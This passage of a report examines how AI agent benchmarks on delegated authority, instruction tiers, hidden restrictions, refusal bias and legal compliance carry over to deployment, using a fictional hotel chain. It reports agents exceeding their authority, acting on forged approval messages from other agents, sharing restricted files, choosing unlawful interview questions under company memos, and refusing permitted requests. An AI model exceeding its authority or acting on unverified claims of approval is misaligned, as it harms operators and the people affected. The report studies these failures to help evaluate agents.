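How much this matters depends on how often exceptions apply to the operator's requests. If the correct response depends on an exception in only 1% of the hotel's requests, the model that ranks highest on rules without exceptions may still make the fewest errors. At 10%, another model could easily make fewer.

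## Delegated authority

Some rules depend on who has given permission, and in a company that permission may pass through several people and programs. Suppose the fictional hotel chain uses a model as a purchasing agent. The system prompt allows the agent to place an order only if the hotel's manager, or someone she has authorised, approves it. The manager can spend up to $10,000. Before going on leave, she authorises her assistant by email to approve linen orders of up to $4,000 until 30 June. He tells the agent to replace the worn towels for no more than $3,000. Then a second AI agent, which tracks stock, sends the purchasing agent a message that the towels now cost $3,600 and that the manager has approved the higher price.

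The purchasing agent has to determine whether the approval required by the system prompt exists. The principle that the system prompt outranks the user doesn't settle this, because nobody in the chain has contradicted the system prompt. Ranking messages by their source can also give the wrong answer, because the user usually ranks above tool results. The assistant types his instruction as the user, while his manager's email reaches the agent through an email tool, so the assistant would outrank his own manager. Models also apply this order unevenly. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured average compliance of 84.6% when a user contradicted the system prompt, but 69.6% when a tool result contradicted the user.

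### One purchase through the chain

People cannot delegate more authority than they have. The spending limit at the end of a chain of delegation is therefore the smallest limit in the chain, here $3,000, and the authority ends on the earliest expiry date.

| Order | Correct response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Towels, $2,800, 20 June | Place the order | Within every limit |
| Towels, $3,600, 20 June | Ask the assistant | Above the agent's limit but within the assistant's |
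| Towels, $4,500, 20 June | Ask the manager | Above the assistant's limit |
| Towels, $2,800, 3 July | Ask the manager | The assistant's authority has expired |
| Kettles, $200, 20 June | Ask the manager | The assistant may approve only linen |

A model that asks whenever it is unsure would stop in the right places but could still ask the wrong person. If the assistant approves the $4,500 order, the agent has approval from someone who had no authority to give it.

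The stock agent's message would change the second row if it were true, because the manager can approve $3,600 herself. But the purchasing agent sees only the message, which anything with access to the channel could have written. Better proof would be a record that only the manager can create, with the item, the amount and an expiry date.

*MasDrift* (2026) describes how limits can also weaken or disappear as a task passes along a chain of agents, even when the goal survives every handoff. If the purchasing agent passed the job to a third agent as "replace the worn towels", the $3,000 limit would be lost without anyone deciding to remove it.

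### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests only delegation from one user to one agent. Each of the 156 short synthetic scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models judged each one five times.

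The models chose the students' majority label in 51% to 73% of cases. This score is a weak guide to whether a model understands permission. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that checks only for certain keywords, and it scored 69%, higher than eight of the ten models. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models' decisions changed in 46% to 71%.

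Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. The model could ask the user a question instead of acting, but the prompt didn't show a proposed action or mention permission. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model asked the user.

| Model | Judging a proposed action | Acting with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 |
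| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 0.4 |

Every model asked less often when it had to do the work than in the judging test. The ranking of the models also changed. The Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.21, mostly because of the two Gemini models; without them it is 0.74. An operator who chose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for its caution in the judging test would have got the model that asked second least often when doing the work.

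The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differ in several ways. The judging test lists asking for permission as a possible answer, which may remind the model to consider it. A lower rate also isn't always worse, since the students thought the agent should act without asking in nearly half of the scenarios.

When a run ended with a question, Pochampally replied with a fixed approval. After a simple request for permission, the models went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. The approval worked less well for the other 107 questions, which offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed permission with a request for information. Only a third of the timing questions led to action. Busy managers answer this way too, but "yes" doesn't tell the purchasing agent what to do if it asked whether to pay $3,600 now or wait for a sale.

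### Explicit rules with the facts supplied

Three of the models also took tests in which a written rule determined the answer. Each rule took one of four forms and used up to two conditions, P and Q. The examples below are invented.

| Form of the rule | Example: the agent may order if | Combinations of P and Q that permit the order |
|---|---|---|
| P | the price is within the limit | 2 of 4 |
| P and Q | the price is within the limit and the supplier is approved | 1 of 4 |
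| P and not Q | the price is within the limit, unless the budget is frozen | 1 of 4 |
| P or Q | the price is within the limit or the manager has signed | 3 of 4 |

Pochampally tested every combination in six domains, such as calendars and purchasing, for a total of 96 cases. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should ask. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 100%, Claude Sonnet 5 97.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 97.3%. None attempted an unauthorised action. The errors were six unnecessary questions and a few invalid replies.

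The other external check used 17 decision points adapted from tau-bench's retail tasks: eight cancellations, eight address changes and one payment change. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before each change, a step that tau-bench's usual scoring can miss. All three models acted when the customer had confirmed and held back when the customer had not. But each model faced only 34 calls without confirmation under the original policy. An agent that skipped confirmation 5% of the time would still have about a 17% chance of a perfect record (0.95³⁴), even if the calls were independent.

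These results are good evidence that current models can apply a short permission rule once they know the facts. In the purchasing chain, most of the difficulty is in establishing the facts. The tests state whether P and Q hold, and the retail cases treat the customer's identity as already checked. But the purchasing agent would have to work out from two emails and a message whether the manager has signed.

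Pochampally similarly notes that because the scenarios in the whole set are invented, they can't show how common such decisions are in practice or what users would want the agent to do. The retail cases are also single decisions with no conversation before them, and they don't measure success on complete tasks.

### Numbered tiers

A chain can also produce instructions that conflict, as when the manager and her assistant name different suppliers. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test whether models can resolve such conflicts when each instruction carries a numbered tag and the lowest number wins. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks. About half ask for a short program that follows tagged style instructions. For the other half, the team took prompts from 46 real-world agents in an earlier benchmark and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write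 instructions that contradict the original ones. In one task, a therapist agent's prompt includes a tier 3 instruction to share relatable breakup experiences. An added tier 1 instruction overrides it by forbidding personal stories.

A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction, and in the coding tasks the program must also work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score, 42.7%. Newer models didn't do better on the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 52.5% and Claude Opus 5 50.4%, although the last two ran with different sampling settings.

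All-or-nothing scoring makes these figures lower than the success rate for a single decision. GPT-5.6 Sol followed all six winning style instructions in 57.9% of the coding tasks. If the six were equally hard and independent, it followed each about 91% of the time. For an agent approving one purchase, an error rate near 9% is a better starting estimate than one near 42%, though approving a purchase is very different from following a style instruction.

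To study the effect of the number of tiers, Zhang and colleagues built versions of the coding tasks with 6, 8 and 12 tiers, each with six winning instructions. Accuracy fell between the easiest and hardest versions, with drops ranging from 7 points for a small Qwen model to 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the average number of conflicts also rose with the number of tiers, from none to 9.8, so the conflicts alone may explain the drop. A company with twelve grades of staff who rarely contradict each other might therefore see only a small drop.

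Rates also depended on the form of the tag. When the team switched to tags in which the highest number wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the coding tasks. As with COPAL's judges, the ranking was much more stable than the percentages, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 for ten models across the whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues assigned the tiers at random, which probably makes the tasks harder than real conflicts. In one task, the top-ranked instruction tells a coding agent to leave at least two problems unsolved. In a company, the more senior instruction is usually sensible, so a model could often reach the right answer from context even if it ignored the tags.

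### Labels, job titles and emails

ManyIH-Bench assumes that the software around the model has already assigned the right tier to each instruction, so the model only has to notice a conflict and compare two numbers. If the messages instead carry the titles "head of operations" and "finance manager", the model needs facts about the company, such as which of the two controls this budget, up to what amount, and whether either has handed the decision to a deputy. With an email, the model also has to judge whether the person named in the signature sent it.

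Some evidence suggests that models respond much more to declared authority than to implied authority. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), descriptions of credentials and expertise produced a 6% asymmetry in the models' behaviour, which could be chance. When the researchers stated whose "judgment takes precedence", the asymmetry rose to 35%. The 6% comes from a pilot study and the 35% from the full experiment, so other differences between the two studies may have contributed to the increase.

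People don't agree about implied authority either. Pochampally has 12 pairs of scenarios in which the user either requests an action or asks for something narrower. In one narrower request, the user asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report back, and the agent could also move a meeting. The narrower requests cut the models' rate of acting by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the students, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and the majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12. Three students can't represent an operator's staff, but their answers show that a scenario about implied authority may have no obvious correct answer. A labelled tier avoids this problem, so it is easier for researchers to score as well as for models to read.

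Job titles may also affect how far a model trusts a claim. *EAIR* (2026) describes 480 trials in which reviewing models received the same wrong conclusion, attributed to a vice-president, a senior lawyer, an intern or an unlabelled agent. Only the attribution varied, so any difference in the replies must come from it. An operator could copy this design. The vice-president also controlled the reviewer's staffing, so the researchers ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the title from the effect of that control.

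### Messages, proofs and payments

The stock agent's message most resembles the situations in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the example of a $100 expense claim that nobody has approved. One agent may deliver a message that the claim is approved without having the right to approve it. A company might require signatures from two of three named people. Even with those signatures, no money moves until an agent requests the payment and the payment tool accepts the proof. A valid proof ties the signatures to a particular action, object, scope and time window, so a signature for $2,800 of towels in June wouldn't cover $3,600 in July.

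The researchers gave four models false claims with invalid proofs. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, but Nemotron 3 Super did so in 52.1% and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. The tool blocked every request because the researchers programmed it to reject invalid proofs. A benchmark that checks only the final database would give Llama a perfect score, while one that counts requests would fail it in more than half of the trials. The perfect score would transfer only to operators whose tools also reject invalid proofs.

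Even a perfect check can't establish that the claim is true, because the tool will accept a false approval signed with the manager's stolen credentials. Models also have difficulty telling whether a signed claim is true. In a separate study of 24 tasks, a signed delegation made Claude and Nemotron at least 33 percentage points more likely to request the action when the claim was false, with a similar increase when it was true.

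Expiry dates were easier for models to use. When the researchers reused an expired proof, requests fell by 73 points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude and 33 for Nemotron, but only 3 for Llama. The route a message took seemed to matter little if its text stayed the same, and none of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect. When intermediate agents could rewrite the message, ten comparisons did, but no single effect appeared in as many as three of the four models.

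One of the clearest results comes from Llama alone. In 80 tasks, it never requested the action on a false claim when too few people had signed, and always did when enough had. Claude and Nemotron produced correctly formatted output in the pilot for this experiment, but Zhu and colleagues excluded them because they didn't behave as the control tests required. The team acknowledges that this rule removed models for being cautious. It also left only a model already known to behave roughly as the experiment expected. In another test, the same Llama model requested the action on 98.3% of false claims with no signature, so its perfect record here is weak evidence of how it would treat the stock agent's message. The team also discarded its only experiment on a complete chain, after finding that the forwarding agents had produced malformed output.

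### How much of a chain the tests contain

None of these three studies tests whether a limit still holds as authority passes from one person to the next. In DelegationBench, the user always has the right to give the instruction, so the model never has to check who granted that right. ManyIH-Bench replaces the history of an approval with a number. Zhu and colleagues include signers, scope and expiry, but in constructed tasks with proofs in a fixed format. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists nine things a full benchmark should measure, including whether authority narrows at each handoff, whether the system rejects expired authority and how often it blocks legitimate work. It describes such tests as underdeveloped.

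According to Pochampally, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) turns 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority into 286 tasks, and four models exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the setup. Ordinary pressure to finish the job caused this more often than hidden malicious instructions did. Because every task is based on a real failure, the rates probably overstate how often this happens in everyday work, but the kinds of failure are more likely to be ones an operator will meet.

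All ten models asked users less often when acting than when judging what to do, which makes this the finding most likely to carry over to production. An operator should expect an agent to check with its users less often than a question-and-answer test suggests, but should not rely on the measured size of the drop. The gap between requests and completed actions should also appear wherever tools check permissions. The percentages from ManyIH-Bench and the signature experiments depend too much on the labels and proofs used in those tests to predict production behaviour.

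The near-perfect scores on explicit rules could carry over if the operator works out the chain of delegation before the model sees it. The hotel's software could check the manager's delegation and give the purchasing agent an explicit rule that the assistant may approve linen orders of up to $4,000 until 30 June. The agent's decision would then be much like those in the tests. If the agent has to work out the same permission from a mailbox, those scores are very weak evidence of how well it will do.

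## Organisation-specific wording and facts missing from the prompt

Ordinary policies can also depend on information that the company's staff have but the prompt leaves out. A policy may use terms that only people at the company understand, such as "tier-2 case". It may use a phrase such as "reasonable wear", which leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Or its wording may be clear, but the prompt may lack a fact needed to apply it.

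Suppose the fictional hotel chain takes a $100 deposit, and a guest who has checked out asks for hers back. The inspection record lists a scratched table that will cost $30 to repair. The first row below has a clean rule like those in benchmarks, and each of the others introduces one problem.

| Rule in the prompt | What the model lacks | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Return the deposit unless the inspection record shows over $50 of damage; the record is attached | Nothing | Return the deposit |
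| Return the deposit unless this is a tier-2 case | The meaning of "tier-2 case" | Look up the term or ask staff, then decide |
| Return the deposit unless the damage exceeds reasonable wear | A dividing line, which the hotel has never drawn | Return it, withhold it or ask a manager, depending on what the hotel accepts |
| The first rule, but without the record | The result of the inspection | Check the record or ask staff before promising anything |

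If staff use "tier-2 case" to mean damage above $50, adding that definition to the prompt makes the second rule equivalent to the first. "Reasonable wear" has no existing definition, so someone at the hotel would first have to decide what it means. In the last row, a model that returned the deposit without checking would be right about this guest and most others, since few guests damage their rooms. A test with a realistic mix of guests could therefore easily fail to show that the model skips the check.

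Private terms remain somewhat difficult for models even when they are defined. In SafePyramid, ten models averaged 28.3% on rules with exceptions, but only 10.7% on similar rules that used invented terms, even though the models were given definitions. Not all of the extra errors would affect a customer. A production prompt may lack such definitions, because an operator that has used a term for years may not notice that the prompt never explains it.

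### Returns with several defensible outcomes

Amazon's return policy requires most products to be in "original or unused condition" but doesn't define the phrase. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from such gaps. GPT-4.1 searched the policy for ambiguous clauses, and two human experts checked its findings. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 500 return requests whose outcome depended on at least one of those clauses. In one, a customer already warned about excessive returns wants to send back headphones tested for two hours, a charger used once and an unopened laptop cover.

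The team cut the 500 requests to 40 and combined each with ten customer characters, such as a policy analyst with a warm manner. In the resulting 400 scenarios, one model played the customer and four others, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, took turns as the shop's agent. A conversation could end with a full or partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, a handover to a person, or the customer giving up.

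All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Much of this variation occurs between runs of the same model. Borkakoty and colleagues ran 98 of the scenarios three times per model and calculated how often two runs reached the same outcome. The last row below is a rough calculation from the overall share of each outcome.

| Runs compared | Same outcome |
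|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b with itself | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |
| Two models choosing at random in the overall proportions | About 20% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 therefore agreed about as often as they would by chance. Repeated runs of GPT-5 agreed only about a third of the time, so a customer could get a different result by starting the conversation again. The simulated customer also varied between runs, which accounts for some of the changes.

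These figures don't apply to ordinary returns. To choose the 40 tasks, the team ran one model three times on each of 60 candidate tasks. They kept all 35 tasks on which its answer varied and only five of the 25 on which it didn't. Unstable tasks make up 88% of the benchmark, compared with 58% of the candidates. The candidates also came from requests written to be ambiguous. A shop whose customers mostly return unopened goods within the deadline should see far more agreement.

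There is some evidence that these tasks have no single correct answer. For ten of them, human annotators who had not seen any model's reply marked every outcome an agent might plausibly choose. They found an average of 4.1 plausible outcomes per task and disagreed about at least one outcome on nine of the ten. A benchmark that accepted only one outcome would count some defensible decisions as errors.

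But the annotators listed possible outcomes without choosing between them. Staff at a real shop might agree that four outcomes are defensible and still nearly always choose the same one, because their manager gives customers the benefit of the doubt. An operator with a settled practice like this can identify wrong replies that a benchmark based on the public policy can't detect.

When the policy is vague, other parts of the prompt can affect the decision. Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent one of five characters, from "direct" to "very helpful". In all four models, direct agents refused returns most often and very helpful ones least often. The description of the very helpful agent also allowed it to bend small rules, so the difference isn't only one of tone. Still, a production prompt with a line about going out of the way for guests could lead to more refunds than a neutral prompt with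 the same policy.

The team also tested whether clearer policies helped by adding a definite reading of each ambiguous clause in 80 scenarios. An automatic judge's average rating for following the policy rose modestly, by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, but a higher rating doesn't show that the models then agreed on the outcome. Another version of the prompt, with explicit constraints on the outcome, scored lower on average than the clarified policy, apparently because the constraints forced some decisions that contradicted the model's own reasoning.

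### Restrictions that the model can't see

The PhantomPolicy benchmark in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* tests the problem in the last row of the deposit table. In one case, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The folder contains an employee handbook, a set-up guide and a file called "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet includes pay guidance that HR added temporarily and that only managers and HR may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool's reply reveals the restriction.

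The other cases leave out different facts, such as whether a contact has left the company. Some depend on what happened earlier in a session. For example, an agent may legitimately read a partner overview and then a confidential financial report, but break the rules by emailing a summary of both to an outsider.

Each of the five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases (90% to 98%). People reviewed every run. If one in 500 sharing requests at a company involved a hidden restriction, a 95% violation rate on those requests would produce about two violations per 1,000 sharing requests.

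The rate is also weak evidence of how well the models reason about policies. If a restricted file looks exactly like an unrestricted one, a model can avoid the violation only by being cautious about both. The instruction to be proactive discouraged such caution and probably raised the rate, though the researchers defend the instruction as typical of how companies deploy agents. They present the study as evidence that the failure occurs, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in use.

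In a second test, the prompt included general company rules but still no information about particular files or people. Violations in the risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. The size of the drop differed sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 54 violations to 15, while GPT-5.4 nano went only from 59 to 51. Results from the first prompt alone would have given an operator little reason to prefer either model.

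It isn't obvious how general rules could help a model that still lacks the deciding facts. The models may have noticed hints in the requests, or they may have become more reluctant to act. The published figures can't settle this, because the researchers didn't count refusals of legitimate requests on the 60 safe cases. They counted only violations, which barely changed (18 across the five models before and 17 after), and a model that refused everything would have had none on either set.

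Giving a checker the missing facts helped more. The researchers built a separate program to block actions that broke a rule, and gave it complete records of the fictional company's people, files and projects. It caught 267 of the 304 violations and raised only five false alarms. This is a best case, because the same team designed the checker's rules and the benchmark's kinds of violation, and because a real company's records are incomplete. In a separate simulation, the checker caught every violation with full records, but only about 52% after the researchers removed a random half of the people and files.

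An operator should check which facts a benchmark gives the model. If the benchmark's tools return a label such as "HR only" with each file and the operator's own tools don't, a good score shows that the model respects labels it won't see in production.

### Readiness to refuse and ability to tell cases apart

A method from psychology called signal detection theory separates the two explanations that PhantomPolicy leaves open. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to 13 models. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share to a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Two quantities then describe the model's behaviour:

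d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. It is 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. The second, the criterion c, is lower for a model that refuses requests of either kind more readily. If a change of wording makes a model refuse more requests of both kinds, c can fall while d′ stays the same.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 short system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 with prompts that put answering first, and it was lower with the refusal-first prompts for all 13 models. Average d′ varied by only 0.21 across the eight priorities. It varied much more between models, from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten tested on the full set of 850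 requests.

Clearer instructions also made models more likely to refuse, without making them noticeably better at telling requests apart. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.36 with explicit prompts that included a default for uncertain cases, while d′ barely changed (2.36 to 2.41). The explicit prompts may have given the models no new information about which requests were harmful. A definition of "tier-2 case" would give a model information it lacked, so it could plausibly improve d′ as well.

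The next table applies these formulas to refund requests at the hotel, with two invented models. Model R is better at telling forbidden refunds from permitted ones (d′ = 3) than Model S (d′ = 2). Both models have c = 0 on the benchmark. The hotel's friendlier prompt raises c to 0.25 for both, a shift about as large as the difference between the refusal and answering prompts in the study.

| Model and prompt | Forbidden refunds paid | Permitted refunds refused |
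|---|---|---|
| Model R, benchmark | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Model R, hotel | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Model S, benchmark | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Model S, hotel | 22.7% | 10.6% |

The benchmark's error rates all differ from those at the hotel. Model R pays more than 1.5 times as many forbidden refunds there as its benchmark score suggests, and it refuses fewer permitted ones. But it still makes fewer errors of both kinds than Model S, so the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

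The ranking survives here because the hotel's wording shifts both models by the same amount. If it raised Model R's c to 0.75 and Model S's to 0.25, the two would pay the same share of forbidden refunds, and a larger shift in Model R's c would put it behind Model S. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the models moved in the same direction, which doesn't mean that they moved by the same amount. In PhantomPolicy, general rules affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 nano very differently, which suggests that the shifts can be unequal. An operator can calculate d′ and c from a benchmark that reports errors on both permitted and forbidden requests. If the benchmark reports only violations, a model that is cautious about every request can appear to be good at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones.

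The study tested harmful and harmless requests, not company policies. Each prompt had a single priority, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern holds in deployed systems that combine many rules with tools and earlier conversation. The three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 requests, too few to compare them reliably. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. For the guest whose inspection record is missing, the correct response is to ask staff, but a simple split between refusing and complying doesn't account for it.

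### What deployed policies look like

*Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a tool that searches a US police department's policies for rules that conflict or repeat each other. The tool divides the department's approximately 84 documents, one of which is 957 pages long, into nearly 20,000 sections. The policies require a two-hour refresher course each year in one place and a four-hour course in another. One rule bars narcotics officers from ever wearing uniform off duty, while another requires uniform on extra-duty jobs. Other rules appear word for word in two places.

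The team made a benchmark of 302 pairs of sections from these documents, including 26 conflicts. The more thorough of the tool's two methods correctly labelled 23 of the 26 conflicts when it was given both sections, and caught 16 when it had to find the sections in the library. The other method, which retrieves sections with similar wording, missed the conflict over uniforms because the two rules share so little wording.

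This tests whether models can find conflicts rather than obey policies, but it points to a problem for any assistant that looks up rules in a company handbook. The assistant may find a two-hour rule, apply it correctly and never see a conflicting four-hour one. In a benchmark with a single consistent policy, the first relevant rule a model finds is much more likely to be enough.

Even a benchmark taken from real documents has gaps. A Claude Haiku model extracted the rules for this one, and the tool also uses a Haiku model to turn documents into lists of requirements. The tool missed the sentence "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", probably because it describes a practice rather than giving a command. That miss was found because the benchmark included the sentence. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that if Haiku regularly fails to extract a type of rule, such as those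 in tables, both the tool and the benchmark will lack those rules and the score won't show the gap.

The benchmark also pairs only rules that share terms, which is a particular weakness for private vocabulary. If one hotel department writes "tier-2 case" and another writes "damage above $50", a search for shared terms may never pair their rules. A company's policy documents are also unlikely to contain the facts hidden in PhantomPolicy, because companies usually keep information about who has left or who may open a file in staff records and file permissions.

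## Legal constraints

A system prompt can also omit laws that bind the operator. The fictional hotel chain can drop its own rule on late cancellations by deleting it from the prompt, but consumer law applies even if the prompt never mentions it. Law can also override the prompt, so a model that follows its prompt exactly may do something unlawful on the operator's behalf.

Legal requirements depend on the place, the date and facts that the prompt may leave out. US federal laws on discrimination in hiring apply to employers with at least 15 employees, so a model that helps with interviews would need information on the company's size. In July 2026 an EU regulation changed the dates on which parts of the EU's AI Act start to apply, and the training data of earlier models probably includes only the old dates. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had to set their test cases about some of the affected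 duties after the new start date of 2 December 2027.

Many statutes also depend on contested terms such as "necessary". Courts and regulators decide what those terms mean, whereas the hotel can decide what "reasonable wear" means in its own policy.

### A deletion request under a retention rule

Suppose the hotel chain operates in Austria and its prompt includes the rule "Keep all guest records for seven years and decline requests to delete them". A guest who stayed last year asks the hotel to delete everything it holds about her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure in several situations, for example when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right does not cover data that the company must keep under another law or needs for a legal claim.

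| Record | Company's rule | Likely position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing profile | Keep | Delete |
| Invoice | Keep | Keep for as long as tax law requires |
| Emails about a damage charge she disputes | Keep | Keep while the hotel needs them for the dispute |
| Notes on her room preferences | Keep | Depends on whether the hotel still needs them |

Following the prompt will probably break the law on the first record, but deleting everything may break tax law. The safest reply is probably to accept the request, explain that the hotel may have to keep some records, and pass it to whoever handles privacy. A benchmark that took its answer key from the prompt would mark this reply wrong, because the prompt's rule is to decline. The models that obeyed operators most strictly would score highest and expose the hotel to the most legal risk.

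### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the rule "Comply with applicable laws" system-level authority. Only OpenAI can give instructions at that level, and those instructions outrank the operator's. A model that followed the document would therefore not apply the hotel's retention rule to the marketing profile if it recognised that the rule was unlawful.

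Under this brief rule, legal constraints may depend on where the operator and the user are, but the rule includes no example of an unlawful company policy and doesn't specify how sure a model should be before setting a policy aside. OpenAI also acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The rule's wording also changes between editions. In the first, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity".

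*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a stricter proposal for "law-following" agents, which would refuse illegal actions even when the people they act for order them. But an agent can be wrong about the law. If it wrongly concluded that the GDPR required the hotel to delete the invoice, its refusal to follow the retention rule would itself create a breach.

### Company policies that conflict with hiring law

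*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) is the most direct test of such a conflict. It gave 18 models a list of 200 interview questions, 50 of them unlawful under US federal law, and asked each model to choose 25 for a job interview. A random selection would be 25% unlawful on average. In some trials the model was given only a job description, and in others it was also given a memo, such as an internal policy that made certain personal topics mandatory or an insurer's demand that candidates have no pre-existing conditions.

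With only job details, no model chose more than 6.6% unlawful questions on average. Under the policy memo, six models exceeded 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.0% to 63.4%, or about 16 of the 25 questions, which is so far above chance that it must have been picking out the questions the memo called for. Newer models often did better. Under the insurance memo, GPT-4o-mini chose 41.7% unlawful questions and GPT-5.4 only 0.6%. Human resources professionals also chose more unlawful questions under the policy memo, but their increase, from 1.2% to 11.6%, was smaller than that of the worst models.

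A model's rate without a memo poorly predicted how much a memo would raise it, with a Spearman correlation of 0.36 across the 18 models, which could easily be due to chance. A benchmark in which every company policy is lawful may therefore do little to help an operator predict which models will resist an unlawful one.

The policy and insurance memos also had more effect than a senior manager's memo that acknowledged the hiring guidelines and asked the model to go beyond them. This is a bad sign for production, where an unlawful rule is more likely to look like ordinary policy than like a request to ignore the law.

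The rates may not hold for production system prompts. Nghiem and colleagues put the memo in the task and used the system message only for a one-line description of the employer, so they didn't test an unlawful rule in the system prompt, where it would have more authority. They also switched off extended reasoning in three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted a refusal to choose any questions as 0% unlawful.

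A reminder of about 93 tokens that named the relevant laws lowered the median model's rate by 10.6 percentage points under the policy memo. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across all four memos fell from 36.9% to 1.2%. Replacing the reminder with about 1,700 tokens of legal text made almost no further difference. The models seem to have already had the legal information but needed an instruction to apply it.

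### Unlawful actions that nobody requested

A model can also break the law when no one has asked it to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents ordinary requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection, copyright and consumer protection. The system prompts included instructions adapted from industry practice but left out the relevant law. A program checked the values that the agents passed to their tools. Of the seven models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3% of scored runs, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%.

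In this test, adding the legal text and an instruction to comply made a negligible difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that received them. That seems to contradict *HireWatch*, but the tasks are quite different, and it may be easier to recognise an unlawful question in a list than to see that one setting in a function call breaks data-protection law. With one model and wide margins of error, the result doesn't show that such instructions are useless for agents.

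The 55.3% may make these models look worse than they are. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every run in which the model didn't call the required tool, which left only about 30% of runs in the worst category. If a model stopped to ask whether it had a customer's consent, that run wouldn't have counted in its favour. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

### DeonticBench and the supplied statute

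*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply legal rules they are given. Each of its 6,232 tasks supplies the rules, the facts and a question, such as how much tax a person owes. The tasks cover US federal tax, state housing law, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees, although the baggage rules are company policy rather than law. Housing accounts for 5,314 of the tasks.

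The model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, to compute the answer. An amount counts as correct if it is within $1 of the answer key. For yes-or-no questions, the score is macro-F1, which averages how well the model identifies each of the two answers, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common one. An unreadable answer or a program that doesn't run counts as an error.

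The team reports results on a smaller set of hard tasks, which it selected by automatic filtering and human checks.

| Hard tasks | Number | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amount owed | 35 | 44.4% correct | o3, program without examples |
| Airline baggage fees | 80 | 90.8% correct | o3, program with examples |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 30 | 70.0 macro-F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer |
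| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 macro-F1 | GPT-5.1, direct answer |
| State housing law | 78 | 46.8 macro-F1 | GPT-5.1, program with examples |

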